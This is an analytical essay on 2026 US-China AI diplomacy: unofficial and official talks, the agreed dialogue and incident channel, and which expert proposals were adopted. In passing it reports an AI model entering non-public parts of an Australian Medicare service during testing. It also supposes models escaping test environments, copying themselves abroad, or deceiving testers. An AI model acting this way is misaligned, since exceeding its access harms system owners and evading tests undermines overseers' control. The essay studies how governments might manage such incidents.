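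At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Chinese participants in the Pentagon's nuclear dialogue had applied "strategic stability" to the whole relationship between the two countries, not just to nuclear forces, and the White House fact sheet now used the term the same way. Years of expert discussion may have made the phrase easier for Washington to accept, but Chinese diplomats could have asked for it without any help from experts.

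### Unofficial talks over the summer

Samm Sacks, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. She told NPR that they were "very substantive" and that she kept hearing a sense of "shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan, the retired general, noticed that the Chinese participants admitted for the first time that China was behind in some areas, but said AI was too important not to discuss.

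This new frankness in the Track 2 meetings may have been a result of the leaders' decision to hold official talks, rather than a cause of the official agreement that followed in September. Xi had already agreed to official talks in May, and Chinese experts knew it. It is much safer for them to show interest in a subject once the country's leader has endorsed it. The two sides' priorities had changed less. NPR reported that the Americans were still most worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, and China about the stability of its political system and making its own hardware.

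Serving officials joined a broader meeting in Beijing on 25 August, the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) lists representatives of Chinese government departments, local governments and think tanks. The Americans came from organisations including the Asia Society, and the article mentions no serving American official. The agenda covered AI, political trust, trade and science. The article appeared while the meeting was still under way, so it gives no results. It says earlier rounds produced "concrete proposals" but names none.

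The dialogue took place a month before Xi's visit to Washington, and the Asia Society had published its roadmap for official AI talks in June, so the society's representatives had a good opportunity to explain their ideas to Chinese officials. No public account records whether they did, or whether anyone passed the ideas on to the negotiators.

Supporters of official talks did not always help their case abroad. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is sensible for a sceptical Congress, but it also confirms some Chinese experts' fear that Americans would use safety work to collect intelligence. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because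 it was afraid of losing the AI race, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

### The New York exchange and the September agreement

The first official exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade with the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and extending an earlier trade arrangement.

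Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*). The little that is known about the AI discussion comes from the American side. Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

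Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, as the visit ended, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost sentence for sentence. Negotiators had evidently agreed on a text but not on all of its wording.

| | United States | China |
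|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Scope | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Lead official | Not named; Bessent handled the New York talks | Not named; He Lifeng led the trade delegation |
| Topics added before Shenzhen | Testing before release; human judgement | None in the public summary |
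| Who staffs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York meeting as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" November probably comes from translation.

The difference in names was deliberate, at least in Washington. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing kept writing "AI". The leaders may have agreed that each government could use its own term, or the White House may have overstated what Xi had accepted. The disagreement is mostly harmless if Washington means AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and nobody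 has built one. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the model that failed was not a superintelligence, so the channel did not apply.

American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

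### What would count as an incident

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would answer a warning, what would justify sending one, or what the other government should do next. These questions would arise in a case like that of June 2026, when one of OpenAI's models, during internal training and testing, entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients.

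If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have decided that the event was too minor to report, since the model apparently took no personal data. But a Chinese official who found an American AI system inside a government network would probably have wanted to know at once that it was an accident. If Chinese officials had discovered the intrusion first, they might have treated it as espionage, and a late American explanation would have sounded like an excuse. Christopher LaRoche similarly warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for reporting incidents and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

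A low threshold would have disadvantages too. Frequent warnings could make officials take each one less seriously. A warning would also give away information, because reporting that a model has broken out of a secure test environment reveals that the model can do so. Guest and Williams had raised the same concern about Track 2 talks. And a government could misuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient would need a way to check this.

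At an event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments begin with "selective sharing", exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily. Officials could practise using the channel on an incident that companies had already disclosed. They would learn whom to call and which questions the other side asks without revealing anything new. Selective sharing would be less useful in a sudden emergency, when the important facts are secret or not yet known.

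### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The committee is the non-profit that runs the Track 2 talks on the digital economy. Sarah Beran, the former National Security Council official, became its president after the dinner, according to Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

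Bessent expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology. He also confirmed plans for a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned the countries' interests would not always coincide. Six days later, the Commerce Department again took steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a threat to the fragile détente.

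Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's readout, republished in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes one sentence on AI from Xi's remarks. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention the new dialogue or the incident channel. Trump reportedly called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", between remarks on energy and Taiwan. At the same summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

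The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. If so, they had extended the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to the rest of their armed forces. But in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described a narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that finds and attacks a tank by itself would break the first promise but perhaps not the second, which covers only major operations.

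Xinhua's readout contains neither version. Xi's sentence about human control applies to AI in general and does not mention the military. In 2024, both governments published the same wording on nuclear weapons. Until they publish matching wording again, Bessent's account is useful evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but it only weakly supports any claim about what they promised.

It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and no readout of a separate session is known. Officials may have met privately, treated the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, or missed their deadline. In October, Chan had hoped the November meeting would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, and he thought both were feasible. Neither government appears to have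 announced progress on either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals and results

aisafetychina collected several proposals that Chinese experts published around the May summit. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's talks with Brookings, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She wanted narrow steps such as exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined AI accidents, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents.

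Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 nuclear promise, and China and the United States to work out more detailed rules. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses were unacceptable.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incidents, testing and the detection of fake content, but only if they were reciprocal. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. She also wanted developing countries to have a say in global rules.

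The table compares these and other proposals from before the September agreement with the published results. "Absent" means absent from public statements, since the governments may have agreed on more in private.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resume official talks on AI | National Committee's delegates in October 2025; Zhao Hai | Adopted |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | Xiao; Cai | Adopted, but without published rules |
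| Name emergency contacts in the responsible agencies | Xiao | Absent |
| Exchange testing methods | October 2025 delegates; Xiao; Cai | Partly adopted: Bessent expects it, but Beijing's summary omits it |
| Keep dangerous models from non-state actors | Siddiqui and colleagues; Xiao | Partly adopted: Bessent's aim in May, but not in the September texts |
| Require human approval for weapons use in peacetime encounters | Colin Kahl, in a Brookings publication | Partly adopted: Bessent reports a vaguer promise on military AI |
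| Extend the nuclear promise to other countries and add detailed rules | Sun | Absent |
| Protect AI data centres or other critical infrastructure from cyberattack | October 2025 delegates; Xiao | Absent |
| Hold exercises and agree on terms | Xiao | Absent: the governments use different names even for the dialogue |
| Avoid new technology restrictions just before talks | Xiao | Absent: Washington tightened chip controls three days before Shenzhen |

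A proposal can resemble a later agreement without having caused it. The best example is the incident channel, which Xiao and Cai both recommended in some form in May, four months before the governments agreed to it. American officials could have reached the idea without reading anything from Tsinghua or Fudan. The Biden administration had already discussed a direct line for AI emergencies with Xi and his foreign minister, and the Trump administration brought its own proposal to New York. The basic idea also goes back to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

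The exchange of testing methods is a slightly better case for influence. In October 2025 the National Committee's delegates had recommended official talks on compatible testing, and a year later Bessent told the same organisation that Washington expected to discuss testing. He or his staff may well have known about the recommendation, but they had other sources for the idea. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that called for tests of frontier models, according to Xiao, so Bessent was also describing existing American policy. He was speaking at an anniversary dinner, which gave him some reason to choose a subject that would please his hosts.

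The governments adopted the more general ideas, which many people had suggested, but few of the more distinctive proposals, which would be easiest to trace to a source.

### Knowledge and authority

Xiao's article of 3 September describes an "expertise-authority gap". People in companies, universities and specialised safety organisations know the most about the dangers of frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage an international crisis. She recommends more technical staff in government and regular channels between officials and outside experts.

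In an emergency, a warning would have to cross this gap twice. If engineers at an American laboratory discovered that a model had copied itself to a server in China, they would tell their managers, who would have to decide which government office to call. Officials there would have to understand the problem well enough to describe it to their Chinese counterparts, who would then have to find someone able to locate the copy and shut it down. The best people to do that may work at a cloud company or a university laboratory. At each step, someone might leave out an important technical detail or wait for permission to pass it on. The Asia Society's roadmap had identified much the same weakness in June.

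Running the talks through finance and trade officials still has clear advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng have access to their leaders and meet regularly, so the AI dialogue did not need a new schedule or new delegations. They can also bargain over subjects that the officials in Geneva had to leave aside. If Beijing wants fewer restrictions on its companies, it can raise the matter with people who have some say over those restrictions. Economic officials also already deal with technology companies, whose staff know the most about frontier models. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, attended both the May and September summits.

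Huang's presence also shows that expertise in AI hardware gets into such meetings more easily than expertise in safety testing. A chip executive is not the obvious person to explain how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Trade delegations have little time for such questions when they must also discuss tariffs and investment in the same meeting. Safety also risks becoming something to trade. If Washington offers to discuss testing in return for soybean purchases, Beijing may reasonably conclude that the Americans do not consider testing very urgent.

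Bessent's other duties make this worse. Over the summer he suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies accused of copying American models. In November he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If a Chinese laboratory reports a serious failure to its own government, the report may reach Bessent, so the laboratory has to consider whether he will use it as a safety warning or as a reason for sanctions. The diplomats who led the Geneva talks had a similar problem with export controls but did not threaten the companies themselves.

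The choice of ministries also affects which unofficial groups have access to the talks. The National Committee's digital-economy delegates discuss trade and AI together, and Bessent attended the committee's dinner. The Brookings-Tsinghua group is best connected to the military and foreign ministries, so some of its work, such as the glossaries and the proposals on nuclear command, may have to pass through a ministry that is not leading the talks. Xiao suggests a regular joint technical working group. This could help both kinds of expert, provided the governments let its members travel and protected them from trouble at home for taking part.

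### Leadership, arms control and a slowdown

In mid-September, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems. NPR reported that this "did not go over well in China". The reaction was predictable, because a slowdown could easily look from Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead. The companies had the best models, and their government was restricting the chips that Chinese competitors needed to catch up. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind the American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 9% in May, according to China Daily.

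A slowdown on equal terms might still suit both countries if they came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other. Track 2 groups could, for example, work out how to check that laboratories were complying or how long a pause should last. But no Chinese or American expert can promise that the other country will stop when theirs does.

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in Track 2 economic talks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made a broader version of this point. Two days before the New York exchange, he told NPR that the moment called for leadership but that he saw "a vacuum", which unofficial talks could not fill. They could buy time and prepare for official contact. The leaders acted within a week, which made his description of a vacuum outdated but supported the rest of his argument. Experts had discussed AI accidents for years, but the governments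 agreed on an incident channel only once Trump and Xi wanted one. Chan likewise thought that a "green light from the top in China" was valuable even if the first official talks achieved little.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. He replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Cold War missile negotiators could count launchers and interceptors, but there is no agreed way to count dangerous AI capabilities, and a developer can copy a model in minutes. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

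His objection applies most strongly to limits on what each country may build, and less to the incident channel, which restricts nothing, or to an exchange of testing methods. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could make AI safer without binding either government. He suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build isolated environments that contain them. The United States and China could compare methods for both without giving up any models, but they would have to send people who have run such tests.
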